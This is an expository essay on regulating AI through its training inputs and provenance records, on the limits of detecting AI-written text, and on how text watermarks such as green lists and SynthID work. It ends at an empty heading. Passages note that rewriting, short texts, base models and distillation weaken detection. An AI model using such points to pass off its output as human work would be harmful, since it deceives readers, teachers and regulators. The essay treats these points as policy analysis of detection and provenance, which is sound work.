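# Governing AI through its training inputs when its outputs pass for human work

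## What it means to govern AI by its inputs

Input control means regulating artificial intelligence through the data, computing power and training process used to make it. A rule of this kind may limit an input or require someone to record or certify it. For example, a law might make developers list the books in a training set. The usual alternative is output inspection, which means judging a finished text, image, program or product by examining it, as when a tester asks a chatbot for a nerve-agent recipe.

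AI output now often passes for human work, and an inspector who cannot tell where a text came from cannot enforce a rule that depends on its origin. Regulators of other goods have long faced this problem. Ore from a militia-controlled mine looks like any other ore, and a counterfeit pill can look just like a real one. In both trades, governments and firms turned to provenance, the documented origin and history of a thing, including who made it, from what, and how. To judge whether provenance can also work for AI, it helps to know first what AI's inputs are.

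### Making a model

A language model is a program built around a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which turn a passage of text into a prediction of the next word. The parameters start out random. In training, a computer hides a word from a real sentence, calculates the model's prediction, compares it with the hidden word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this across trillions of words. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, treat this "self-supervision" as the most distinctive feature of generative AI. The hidden word is itself the correct answer, so nobody has to label the text by hand, and the model learns an internal representation of words general enough to use for tasks it wasn't trained to do.

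Each small adjustment to a model during training requires arithmetic, and the total for a training run is called training compute. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips for months.

A model trained only for prediction makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it. People write sample answers and rank competing ones, and further training adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred answers more likely. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training run. Wang and Barocas point out that someone can fine-tune a model without knowing how it was built and without the original developer's knowledge. A developer's record can therefore be complete and honest but still omit changes a later party made to the model.

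### Goods with an invisible history

Economists sort goods by when a buyer learns their quality. You can judge a search good, such as a coat, before you pay for it, and an experience good, such as a bottle of wine, once you drink it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn.

The term has since come to cover two strands of work, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. One concerns repairs and medical treatment, where customers do not know what they need but do notice, for example, whether the car runs afterwards. The other concerns process attributes, such as whether a farmer grew food organically or a fleet caught tuna without harming dolphins. Here buyers know what they want but never find out whether they got it. Human authorship and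 licensed training data are process attributes in this sense.

Verifying an input can change the form of a fraud without ending it. In car repair, customers are traditionally advised to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk, which shows that a part was replaced. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) work out how a dishonest garage cheats, depending on what the customer can check. If the customer can check only that the car runs, the garage does a small repair and bills for a large one. If the customer can check the work but not whether it was needed, the garage does the large repair unnecessarily.

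Models of these markets assume that either the customer can verify the work (the input) or the seller is liable for a bad result (the output). In theory, either protection is enough. When Dulleck and colleagues tested both in a laboratory market with 936 participants, liability made a large difference and verifiability made little or none. This is a reason to doubt that a record of inputs is enough by itself. The finding does not transfer neatly, though, because the laboratory buyers could see whether their problem had been solved. A reader who wanted a human-written essay cannot see whether they got one, and the seller cannot be held liable until someone finds out the truth.

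Lawyers and standards bodies make a related distinction between product rules and process rules. A limit on lead in paint is a product rule, which a chemist can enforce by testing a sample, while a ban on goods made with child labour is a process rule. *Chain of custody* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), separates "product characteristics" from "production characteristics" and notes that production characteristics only sometimes leave a trace in the product. Grinding wood changes the wood, but the absence of child labour or the identity of the first processor normally makes no measurable difference to the product.

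Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which they apply. A technology standard applies while the firm acts, and prescribes equipment or steps. A performance standard applies to results, such as a ceiling on emissions, and leaves the method to the firm. A management standard applies while the firm plans. It requires the firm to study its own hazards, write procedures against them and, in many schemes, keep records for an inspector. Where government can measure results cheaply, performance standards usually work best, because firms can find their own cheapest way to comply. Where firms are similar and their technology is stable, government can sensibly prescribe the technology. Management standards are most useful where neither condition holds.

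Their food-safety case is probably the closest precedent for governing AI by its inputs. American meat inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, a method known as "poke and sniff", which could not detect microbes. Because inspecting the finished product had failed, the US Department of Agriculture began in 1996 to require meat and poultry processors to identify the points in production where they could remove or reduce a hazard, set a limit at each point, monitor it and log the results.

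Frontier AI has the features of the hard case, because its harms are difficult to measure in advance and the technology changes every year. But input control does not fit into just one of these categories. A duty to document training data is a management standard, and a ban on certain data is close to a technology standard. A cap on computing power resembles an example that Coglianese and Lazer give in a footnote. A regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without a detector on the chimney, and they count this as measuring the output. A compute cap similarly uses computing power to predict what a model will be able to do, so it works only as well as the two are correlated.

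### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for governing AI by its inputs runs like this:

1. Some rules turn on facts about origin or making.
2. The output does not reveal those facts.
3. A record of the inputs, or a limit on them, can do the work that inspection cannot.
4. Developers and regulators can in practice record or limit AI's inputs.
5. The inputs determine whatever the rule is meant to protect or prevent.

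If origin matters and outputs hide it, inspecting outputs will fail, but that is no evidence that keeping a record of the inputs would succeed. It may be that nobody can spot an AI-written essay and that nobody can keep an honest record of a training set either, in which case the rule is unenforceable.

For some rules, one premise can be true while another is false. The link between input and aim holds by definition for a law that forbids training on stolen books, because preventing that use is the law's aim. When a law aims to prevent engineered pandemics, the link is an empirical claim and could be false.

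### What advocates say

Each of the three advocates below makes only part of the argument. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects to treating AI like a consumer good whose harms a regulator assesses one by one. The abilities that make a model a good tutor for children also make it useful to criminals, and liability law doesn't offset that harm with the benefit to children. Autonomous agents blur the line between tool and user, which makes it harder to trace an outcome to a responsible person. Some harms also can't be attributed to a single product. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no review of any one phone or app at launch would have caught it. Product rules also miss models that a company uses only in-house.

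Leicht would aim policy at the companies that build models and at who controls data, computing power and the models themselves. Leicht acknowledges that this would allow some preventable scams, job losses and crimes. "Inputs" has a broader meaning there than in this discussion, since it includes whole companies. The argument would be just as strong if AI-written text were easy to tell from human writing.

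Ajunwa and Chang (2026), in *Governing A.I. Across Borders*, start from the problem that AI outputs pass for human work. They cite research in which consumers identified AI-generated content correctly only half the time, and they want provenance for both the generated content and the training data. In their view, international efforts have concentrated on marking content and largely neglected where training data comes from, how good it is, and how the people who label it are treated. They would work through existing bodies such as the World Trade Organization, because otherwise the country with the loosest rules sets the standard for everyone, and they use food labelling as their model of success.

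In the most developed proposal, *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that a model's judgment is borrowed from the people who produced its data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles. Others set the thresholds that determine which safeguards apply to it. If regulators test only the finished model, the responsibility of all these people is overlooked when something goes wrong. Singhal therefore recommends that regulators "govern the data before the model". China already requires lawful sources for training data and the European Union requires a public summary of it, but Singhal complains that enforcement of such rules relies on the developer's own account.

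The remedy combines two inputs, data and computing power. Data is easy to copy and hard to police. Computing power at frontier scale can be detected and counted, but this shows only that a training run took place, not what went into it. So Singhal adds statistical tests for whether a model trained on a given dataset, along with "canary tokens", markers that data owners plant to detect unauthorised use. Singhal concedes that neither proves compliance, but both give an auditor something other than the developer's word. Developers could still choose secrecy, but they would then have to show that their model did not cause a reported harm.

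Wang and Barocas disagree, arguing that regulators should target uses and impacts. One model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, and these uses share almost nothing except technical properties such as size and compute. Regulators choose those properties because they are easy to define and measure, but the properties are often poor proxies for harm, and the resulting rules are broad and shallow. This is a serious criticism of compute limits, but it has much less force against a rule about consent, because such a rule doesn't use the data as a proxy for anything.

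### Four aims that need different facts

Much of the disagreement comes from running together aims that depend on different facts.

A teacher or an editor who wants to know whether a person wrote a particular essay is asking about one work. Even a perfect inventory of everything that went into a model would not answer that question, since the same model might have written the essay, corrected its commas or never touched it. A record made at the time of writing would help, such as drafts, a signed label or a watermark (a statistical pattern in generated content that someone holding the key can detect). This is a problem for the overall argument, because controls on training help least with establishing authorship, which is where indistinguishable output does the most harm. Such controls could help indirectly, for instance if permission to train came with a duty to mark whatever the model produces.

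Whether training data is lawful and consented depends on which works are in the training set, whose they are, and on what terms the developer got them. Two models may answer every question alike even if one developer paid for its library and the other pirated it. Inspecting a model therefore reveals little about how its data was obtained, so the case for input records is strongest here. The difficulty is whether anyone can keep and check such records in practice.

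The position is nearly reversed for dangerous capability, because help with making a pathogen is equally harmful whether the model behind it was large or small, licensed or pirated. Origin does not matter in itself, and testers can examine the model directly, although they may miss things. Inputs matter only to the extent that they predict what the model can do, so the case for governing dangerous capability by inputs depends entirely on the premise that inputs determine it.

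Holding people accountable requires knowing who decided to train or release the model, what they knew, and who could have stopped them. Singhal wants incident reports to cover who made the decisions as well as what the model did. Training records, memos, and meeting minutes can all be evidence of who decided, but a count of chips or documents can't identify that person.

### Chains of custody

Trades that depend on a material's origin already have ways to pass on claims about its source when it changes hands. A material's chain of custody is the sequence of records showing who held it at each step. Chain-of-custody schemes differ mainly in how much mixing of materials from different sources they allow.

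| Model | What may mix | What a buyer can truthfully believe |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Nothing from any other source | This item came from that farm or mine |
| Segregation | Material from several certified sources | Everything in this item is certified |
| Mass balance | Certified and uncertified material | No more left the system as certified than entered it |
| Book and claim | Anything, since certificates trade separately from goods | Somebody, somewhere, produced a matching certified quantity |

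The lower half of the table surprises people. *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016), published by ISEAL, the membership body for sustainability standards, gives worked examples. In one, a factory takes in 160 tonnes of certified and 160 tonnes of uncertified crop over four months and labels half its goods as sourced from certified farms. Its goods average 75 percent certified material in the second month and 25 percent in the third, but the label stays the same and the factory complies. In another, a company keeps a combined account of certified crop for three factories, one of which never receives any. Goods from all three carry the label "33% of our product is sourced from certified farms".

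Everyone in these examples is acting honestly. ISO explains the examples by distinguishing two buyer expectations. A buyer with an item-based expectation wants this particular object to have the characteristic, while one with a market-based expectation wants the purchase to support production of the right kind, whatever ends up in the package. Mass balance and book-and-claim meet only the market-based expectation. Goods can move to a looser scheme as they pass along the supply chain, but not to a stricter one, because nobody can restore the link between material and claim once it is lost.

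Every document in a training set affects the same parameters, so a trained model mixes its inputs about as thoroughly as possible. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), in its part on mass balance, recommends that approach where nobody can tell which outputs came from which inputs. To keep training data lawful, however, it is more useful to segregate it before training begins, so that nothing unlicensed enters the set. A novelist whose book was used without permission has a complaint about that book, and licensing 95 percent of the data does not answer it. Mass balance might suit a weaker aim, such as steering money toward publishers who license their archives. ISEAL's *What do we mean by Chain of Custody?* (2025) describes a compromise, "controlled" mass balance, in which even the uncertified material must meet specified requirements. An AI version might let certified and uncertified data mix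 as long as all of it was lawfully obtained.

The vocabulary applies to AI only by analogy, because the 2020 standard excludes services as final outputs and most people use large models as a service.

### Explaining forty tonnes

The main check on a mass-balance scheme is arithmetic. Suppose a mine certifies 100 tonnes of ore in a year, and the exporter that buys all of it sells 140 tonnes as certified. The auditor has 40 tonnes to explain, and uses a simple inequality:

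certified sales ≤ opening certified stock + (certified purchases × conversion rate) − closing certified stock

The first explanations to check for the gap are innocent ones. The exporter may have begun the year with 15 tonnes of certified ore in its warehouse, which reduces the gap to 25. It may also have bought 20 tonnes from a second certified mine, which leaves 5. It may have sold those last 5 tonnes before buying certified ore to cover them. ISEAL notes that the period for balancing the books can run to a year, so if the scheme's period is still open, the exporter could still buy the 5 tonnes it needs. The exporter would have to support these explanations with last year's closing inventory, the second mine's certificate, and proof that the later delivery arrived.

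Conversion usually widens the gap. If the exporter processes the ore and sells concentrate, 100 tonnes of ore might yield 80 tonnes of concentrate, so the gap to explain was 60 tonnes from the start. Any tonnage that remains unexplained has been laundered, meaning that uncertified ore was shipped under certified papers.

The method can't detect a false claim made at the source, because custody records pass the claim along whether or not it is true. If a mine digs 60 tonnes of ore, certifies 100, and makes up the difference with ore from elsewhere, the exporter buys 100 tonnes and sells 100, and the books balance. Only someone who visits the mine and checks how much it could plausibly yield will notice.

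Regulators rely on this arithmetic. The US organic-food rule published in the Federal Register (2023) requires certifiers to complete mass-balance audits during annual inspections and to make unannounced visits to at least 5 percent of the operations they certify.

Reconciliation works on ore because nobody can sell the same tonne twice without causing a shortfall in somebody's stock. It doesn't work on data, because a developer can use one copy of a book in a hundred training runs and still have it, and a pirated file can be identical to a purchased one. Computing power is more like ore. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed, and run for 90 days at 40 percent of that. Together they do about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the developer declares a training run of 1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, an auditor can ask it to account for the remaining 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>,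 which may have gone to an innocent use such as serving customers.

### Five questions for any scheme

The same questions apply to a bag of ore, a box of pills and a training run.

1. Is there a chokepoint, a stage with so few firms or sites that nearly all supply must pass through a place a regulator can watch? An inspectorate can cover a few dozen refineries. It cannot cover everyone with a shovel. In AI the obvious candidates are chip factories and large data centres; nothing comparable exists for text on the open internet.

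2. Can anyone tie the record to the thing? A tag on a sack is easy to move to another sack. The old part in the trunk is better evidence than an invoice because it is harder to fake. For a model, the equivalent would be proof that these parameters came out of that documented run, with no undeclared fine-tuning afterwards.

3. Can the auditor reconcile the quantities? This takes something that people cannot duplicate at will, a known conversion rate, and a figure at the source that somebody has checked on the spot.

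4. Who appoints and pays the checker? In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found those auditors systematically reporting emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers tried an alternative. According to the evaluation body 3ie, the trial covered 473 plants, and 233 of them got auditors assigned at random, on a fixed fee from a central pool, with independent agencies re-checking a random sample of reports. In the second year those auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Reports became more truthful, and the plants cut their pollution. An AI auditor whom the developer hires and can replace is in the position of the old Gujarat auditors.

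5. Does a test of the thing itself remain as a backstop? The re-checks in Gujarat had force because a second inspector could go back and measure the same chimney. American meat inspectors, too, kept the right to take samples after the paperwork regime came in. A scheme for AI has that support where the aim is to limit dangerous capability, since someone can always run the model and see what it does. Where the aim is to establish who wrote an essay, the re-check may turn up only more paper.

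## How far AI output can still be told from human work

The case for input control assumes that a finished work doesn't reveal how it was made. People who say that AI output has become indistinguishable from human work may mean any of four things, and the evidence for each is different.

They may mean that ordinary readers can't tell, and the consumer research that Ajunwa and Chang cite suggests as much.

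Detectors, which are software that scores a text for signs of AI writing, can pick up habits that readers miss, so they may still identify AI text that readers take for human work. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained detectors that separated human from AI-written scientific abstracts almost perfectly. The result surprised them because people find the task hard.

A stronger claim is that AI output and human work are statistically indistinguishable, meaning that models produce each possible text as often as people do. If that were true, no detector could do better than chance.

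Finally, two works can serve the same function whoever wrote them, as with two correct proofs of a theorem or two programs that sort a list. A program's style may still reveal its author, which matters to an examiner who set it as homework but not to a user who only wants a sorted list.

### A ceiling on every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can perform.

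Total variation distance (TV) measures how differently two sources write. It is 0 when both produce each text with the same probability and 1 when no text could come from both. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' probabilities for each possible text. Suppose an essay can end only with a summary, a question or a quotation. People use these endings 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, and a model uses them 40, 30 and 30 percent of the time. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so TV is half of 20 points, or 0.1.

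AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks texts. Pick one AI text and one human text at random. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives the AI text the higher score, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The limit is:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula above follows from the fact that, wherever the user sets the detector's threshold, the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. If the share caught is plotted on the vertical axis and the share wrongly flagged on the horizontal, both from 0 to 1, the detector's curve can't enter a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV. AUROC is the area under the curve, so it can't exceed 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which multiplies out to that formula.

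If TV is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. If TV is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Even then, a detector that may wrongly flag only one human text in 10,000 could catch at most 50.01 percent of AI texts.

The theorem does not determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that somebody could reduce TV by using an advanced model to imitate human writing, whereas a watermark would increase it.

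*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the formula but considers it too pessimistic, because an investigator often has more than one sample. Its example is a Twitter account that may be a bot. One post might reveal almost nothing, but the account has hundreds. The paper shows that the total variation distance (TV) between sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow, provided the sources differ at all.

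In the example of the three essay endings, the total variation distance (TV) for a single ending is only 0.1. With 100 endings from the same writer, it is at least 0.54, and with 500 it is at least 0.98, because a small preference for quotations shows up in the count over many endings. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so if a new model's output is half as far from human writing, the investigator needs about four times as much text.

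The basic version of this result assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. An account that a person and a model take turns writing violates that assumption, and a teacher may have only one essay. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, considers the two results compatible because one concerns how close the sources are and the other how much evidence a remaining difference can yield. Schnell also points out that there is no single human source. A novelist, a lawyer and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently, as do different models. Good separation between one human source and one model is therefore weak evidence about other pairs.

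### What detectors can do now

Early detectors relied heavily on how predictable a text was to a language model, so they tended to mistake predictable human writing for AI output. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated.

Newer commercial detectors such as Pangram learn from examples. According to Ren and colleagues, developers usually collect text from before 2022, when people wrote nearly all text, ask a language model to rewrite each piece, and train a classifier on both versions. Since the two versions share a topic, the classifier has to learn from differences in the writing.

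In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose models could do the same job without special training. They gave each model one document at a time and a fixed prompt, with no web access or samples for comparison. The model had to list its evidence, then judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. They tried 72 models on a sample of 860 documents and ran ten of them on the full collection of 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, including student essays, peer reviews, news and fiction.

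Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts. It wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English documents that the researchers trusted to be human, a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. Pangram 4.1 also detected 97 percent and flagged none of the human documents. The rule behind the theorem implies that TV is at least about 0.97 for this mix of texts. The models' ordinary prose still overlaps very little with the human prose in these datasets, even though models have become much more fluent since 2023.

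General-purpose models improved quickly at this task. On the smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, judged both ideas and prose correctly 27 percent of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, managed 59 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, 91 percent. Many of the test documents were public and may have been in the models' training data, but accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percent on 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data.

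Results were weaker when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the text. The three best models on the full collection recognised AI prose in 81 to 83 percent of these cases. Part of the shortfall arises because Desai and colleagues counted text as AI prose even when AI had only lightly edited it. In one dataset, the lightest AI edits changed a median of only 2 percent of the words.

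Errors also rose on new material. Among 1,000 news articles published after all the models' release dates, the models flagged as AI-written between 0.5 and 5 percent of those Pangram had judged human. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, about four articles out of 812. Some of these flags may be correct, because nobody verified who wrote the articles, and a model too new for Pangram to recognise may have written some.

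One author works for Pangram Labs, which also gave the project free credits. This matters most for the news articles, where Pangram's own verdicts were treated as the correct answers. But the main result does little to promote Pangram, which came out roughly level with general-purpose models. Pangram costs $376 per thousand documents, while one of those models costs $27.

Other researchers have found similarly low error rates. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, which is again 0.01 percent. It caught only 71 percent of AI text in languages other than English. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 0.04 percent for the slightly older Pangram 3.3. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero made a mistake on 200 human and 200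 AI texts, but a test of that size is too small to distinguish a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 human texts from one that wrongly flags one in 200.

### What a low error rate means for a million texts

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent wrongly flags 100 of every million human-written texts. At 0.5 percent, the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon on new articles, it would wrongly flag 5,000.

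Someone accused of using AI needs to know what share of a detector's flags are correct. That share depends on how common AI writing is among the texts checked. The table assumes a detector that catches 97 percent of AI texts.

| AI texts mixed in with a million human ones | Share of flags that are correct, at 0.01 percent false positives | Share of flags that are correct, at 0.5 percent false positives |
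|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 percent | 16 percent |
| 10,000 | 99 percent | 66 percent |
| 100,000 | 99.9 percent | 95 percent |

The top right figure is worrying because, where few people cheat, most of the people a detector flags will be innocent, even if it wrongly flags only one human text in 200. Every row in that column is for the same detector.

The 0.01 percent figure is uncertain, because one error in 9,687 documents is statistically compatible with anything from about 3 to 575 errors per million. The chance of a false flag also grows with the number of times a person is tested. A student who submits 50 essays to a detector with a 0.5 percent error rate has a 22 percent chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent, and the chance could be much higher for a student whose natural style resembles a model's.

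A detector's score does not establish whether a text is AI-generated. Schnell observes that "98% AI-generated" might be a probability, a raw score, or the share of sentences that look machine-written. Even a probability depends on an assumption about how common AI writing is, and the developer may have calibrated the detector on a collection where half the texts were AI-generated.

These numbers are good enough for many purposes, such as helping a regulator estimate how much of a news site is AI-written or decide which publisher to ask for drafts. Punishing someone because of a single flag is harder to defend, particularly where AI use is rare.

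### Where detection is weaker

Short texts contain less evidence of whether AI wrote them. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three freely available detectors, none of them a leading commercial product, at a false-positive rate of about 5 percent. The best detector caught 59 percent of AI passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. At 10 tokens it caught 11 percent, roughly twice what it would have caught by flagging about 5 percent of passages at random.

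Detectors can also wrongly flag more human writing when passages are short. These detectors average a score over all the tokens in a passage, and that average varies more when there are fewer tokens. A threshold that suits long passages may therefore flag many short human ones by chance. When Janga and Zhan set the threshold of one detector, Binoculars, on 200-token passages and then applied it to 10-token passages, the detector flagged 29 percent of the human ones. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) also found errors concentrated in short texts, with false alarms most common at 34 words and misses most common at 14.

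Ren and colleagues separated human from AI text almost perfectly, even from a single sentence, when the training examples came from the same kinds of source as the test texts. Detectors rarely have that advantage. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Ren and colleagues found that the detector Pangram, which was nearly perfect on older models, flagged only 34 percent of the new model's texts. A detector's developer can retrain it, but until then many of the new model's texts go undetected. Deliberately rewriting AI text also makes it harder to detect.

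Much of what detectors recognise seems to be a style that models acquire during fine-tuning. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their fine-tuned versions the same human-written openings to continue, and kept the continuations similar in length. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5 percent of the fine-tuned models' texts and 9.2 percent of the base models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5 and 2.9 percent respectively.

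This doesn't prove that base models write indistinguishably from people. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector trained partly on base-model text reached 97.33 percent accuracy on it, although the dataset was small. The commercial detectors probably missed the base models' text because few people use these models and training sets contain little of their output. A rule that relied on those detectors would still miss such text, which anyone can generate by downloading a base model.

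Machine-written code has been harder to detect than machine-written prose. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) contains two million code samples in nine programming languages, with the machine-written code coming from 77 models. Orel and colleagues trained detectors on Python, Java and C++ solutions to algorithmic problems, then tested them on other languages and on research and general-purpose software. They describe performance as "far below practical usability", particularly for unfamiliar languages and uses, and for code that a person and a model wrote together. They mostly trained small classifiers and were not trying to build the best possible detector. General-purpose models might do better on code, since they have improved so much at identifying machine-written prose, but good scores on essays are not evidence that they do.

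The total-variation limit on detection holds for any kind of output, including images and audio. But the distance between human and AI work has to be measured separately for photographs, voices and music, because it can't be inferred from results on text.

### When a person and a model both wrote it

A better detector wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of mixed authorship. Schnell describes one writer who drafts an essay alone and asks a model to correct the grammar, another who writes every sentence from a model's outline, and a third who rebuilds a machine draft paragraph by paragraph. Whether any of these texts is "AI-written" depends on whether the label refers to the ideas, the first draft or the final words, and a school and a publisher could reasonably choose different definitions.

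Developers of detectors also have to decide how much AI involvement makes a text count as AI-written. Desai and colleagues couldn't score Pangram on human ideas in AI prose, because Pangram applies an AI label only once the editing passes a threshold. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 places AI translations outside its scope, so the detector wasn't designed to judge an essay that someone wrote in French and had a model translate into English. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), false-positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT were very low when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. They rose when the researchers also counted "mixed", and doing so with a looser confidence threshold raised GPTZero's rate tenfold.

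Even when a detector correctly labels a text as machine-written, the label doesn't establish that anybody broke a rule. Schnell separates the claim that a text resembles machine writing from the claims that a machine produced it, that a particular student used the machine, and that the student wasn't allowed to. Each of the last three needs further evidence. GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures for Schnell's own article and drafted portions of it, while Schnell chose the problem, checked the literature and rewrote most sections. Readers know this because Schnell kept and published a record, and no detector could recover that history from the finished text.

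### What a perfect detector would not reveal

The premise that output hides its origin is therefore false for much long, unedited AI prose. It holds better for short passages, code, mixed human and AI work, and the output of base models. But "origin" so far has meant only whether a person or a machine wrote the words, and applying many of the rules that input control is meant to serve requires knowing more.

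Desai and colleagues also had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to identify the developer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98 percent of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, several of which release open-weight models that anyone can download and run, no detector got more than 35 percent right. Opus 5.5 and two other detectors attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may be the reason. Identifying the exact model was harder still, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

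Human authors can be easier to identify. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55 percent of some 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. Identification depends on how much of a person's other writing the model has seen. Opus 5.5 couldn't identify the author of any of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. The method therefore threatens the anonymity of well-published researchers but is little help to a teacher who wants to confirm that an unpublished teenager wrote an essay.

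Even a detector that made no mistakes and could name the exact model behind any text would not show what data the developer trained the model on, or whether the training was lawful. A novelist could use it to prove that a certain model had written a rival's book, but still wouldn't know whether the developer had trained that model on bought or pirated novels, because a model learns the same things from either.

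## Watermarks and signed labels added when content is made

Marking falls between output inspection and input control. The company that runs the model must build a machine-readable mark into a text or image as the model makes it, but checking for the mark still means examining the finished work. A regulator need only reach the companies that run models, which are far fewer than the people who use them.

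### How a key settles the choice of words

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then draws one at random. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and a random number normally decides between them. A watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows the digits can check afterwards whether the players used them.

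Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, sets out the sequence roughly as follows:

1. The software combines the key with the last few tokens (words or parts of words) to get a starting number, the seed.
2. From the seed it calculates a score for each candidate for the next token.
3. It draws the next token in a way that favours high scores among the tokens the model already thought likely.

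A detector holding the key repeats the calculation on the finished text and looks for more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

The simplest version is the "green list" that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain that the key splits the vocabulary at each step into a green list of favoured tokens and a red list of the rest. The software then raises the model's raw scores for the green tokens by a fixed amount. Someone writing without the key will still use green tokens, but only about as often as chance predicts. The test measures the surplus:

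z = (G − γN)/√(γ(1−γ)N)

N is the number of tokens checked, G is how many of them are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 of the tokens are green. Chance would give about 100 green tokens, so the surplus is 30. The standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 200), or about 7.07, so z is about 4.2. If each token were an independent coin toss, fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

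A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the number of tokens, N, while chance fluctuations grow only with the square root of N. If 65 percent of tokens are green in a text of 40 tokens, z is only 1.9, which a few in a hundred unmarked texts would reach by chance. The same share in 800 tokens gives a z of about 8.5.

### How SynthID-Text differs

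The green list slightly changes how the model writes. Suppose the model would choose "overcast" 60 percent of the time and "grey" 40 percent, and the boost doubles a green word's weight. The chance of "overcast" rises to 75 percent when it is the only green word of the two, and falls to 43 percent when only "grey" is green. These average 59 percent instead of the original 60, so the watermark introduces a small bias.

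SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can avoid this bias. It draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities and runs a tournament in which the candidate with the higher keyed score advances. If the model gives "overcast" a 60 percent chance and "grey" 40 percent, two draws produce the same word 52 percent of the time, and the key has no effect. In the other 48 percent, the key determines which word is chosen. In a single round, "overcast" therefore has an 84 percent chance when it has the higher score and a 36 percent chance when "grey" does, which averages exactly 60 percent. A detector with the key can compute which word was favoured at each choice, while the model's overall word probabilities stay the same.

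The real system runs more rounds, which strengthens the signal, and it has a second setting that accepts some distortion to strengthen it further. Nemecek and colleagues point out that even in the undistorted setting, using one fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike.

The tournament can hardly mark text when the model is nearly sure of the next word, because it rarely has different words to choose between. If the model is 99 percent sure of a word, two draws will differ only about 2 percent of the time. For example, there is only one right way to continue "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Much of a computer program is similarly predictable.

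### How reliable the test is

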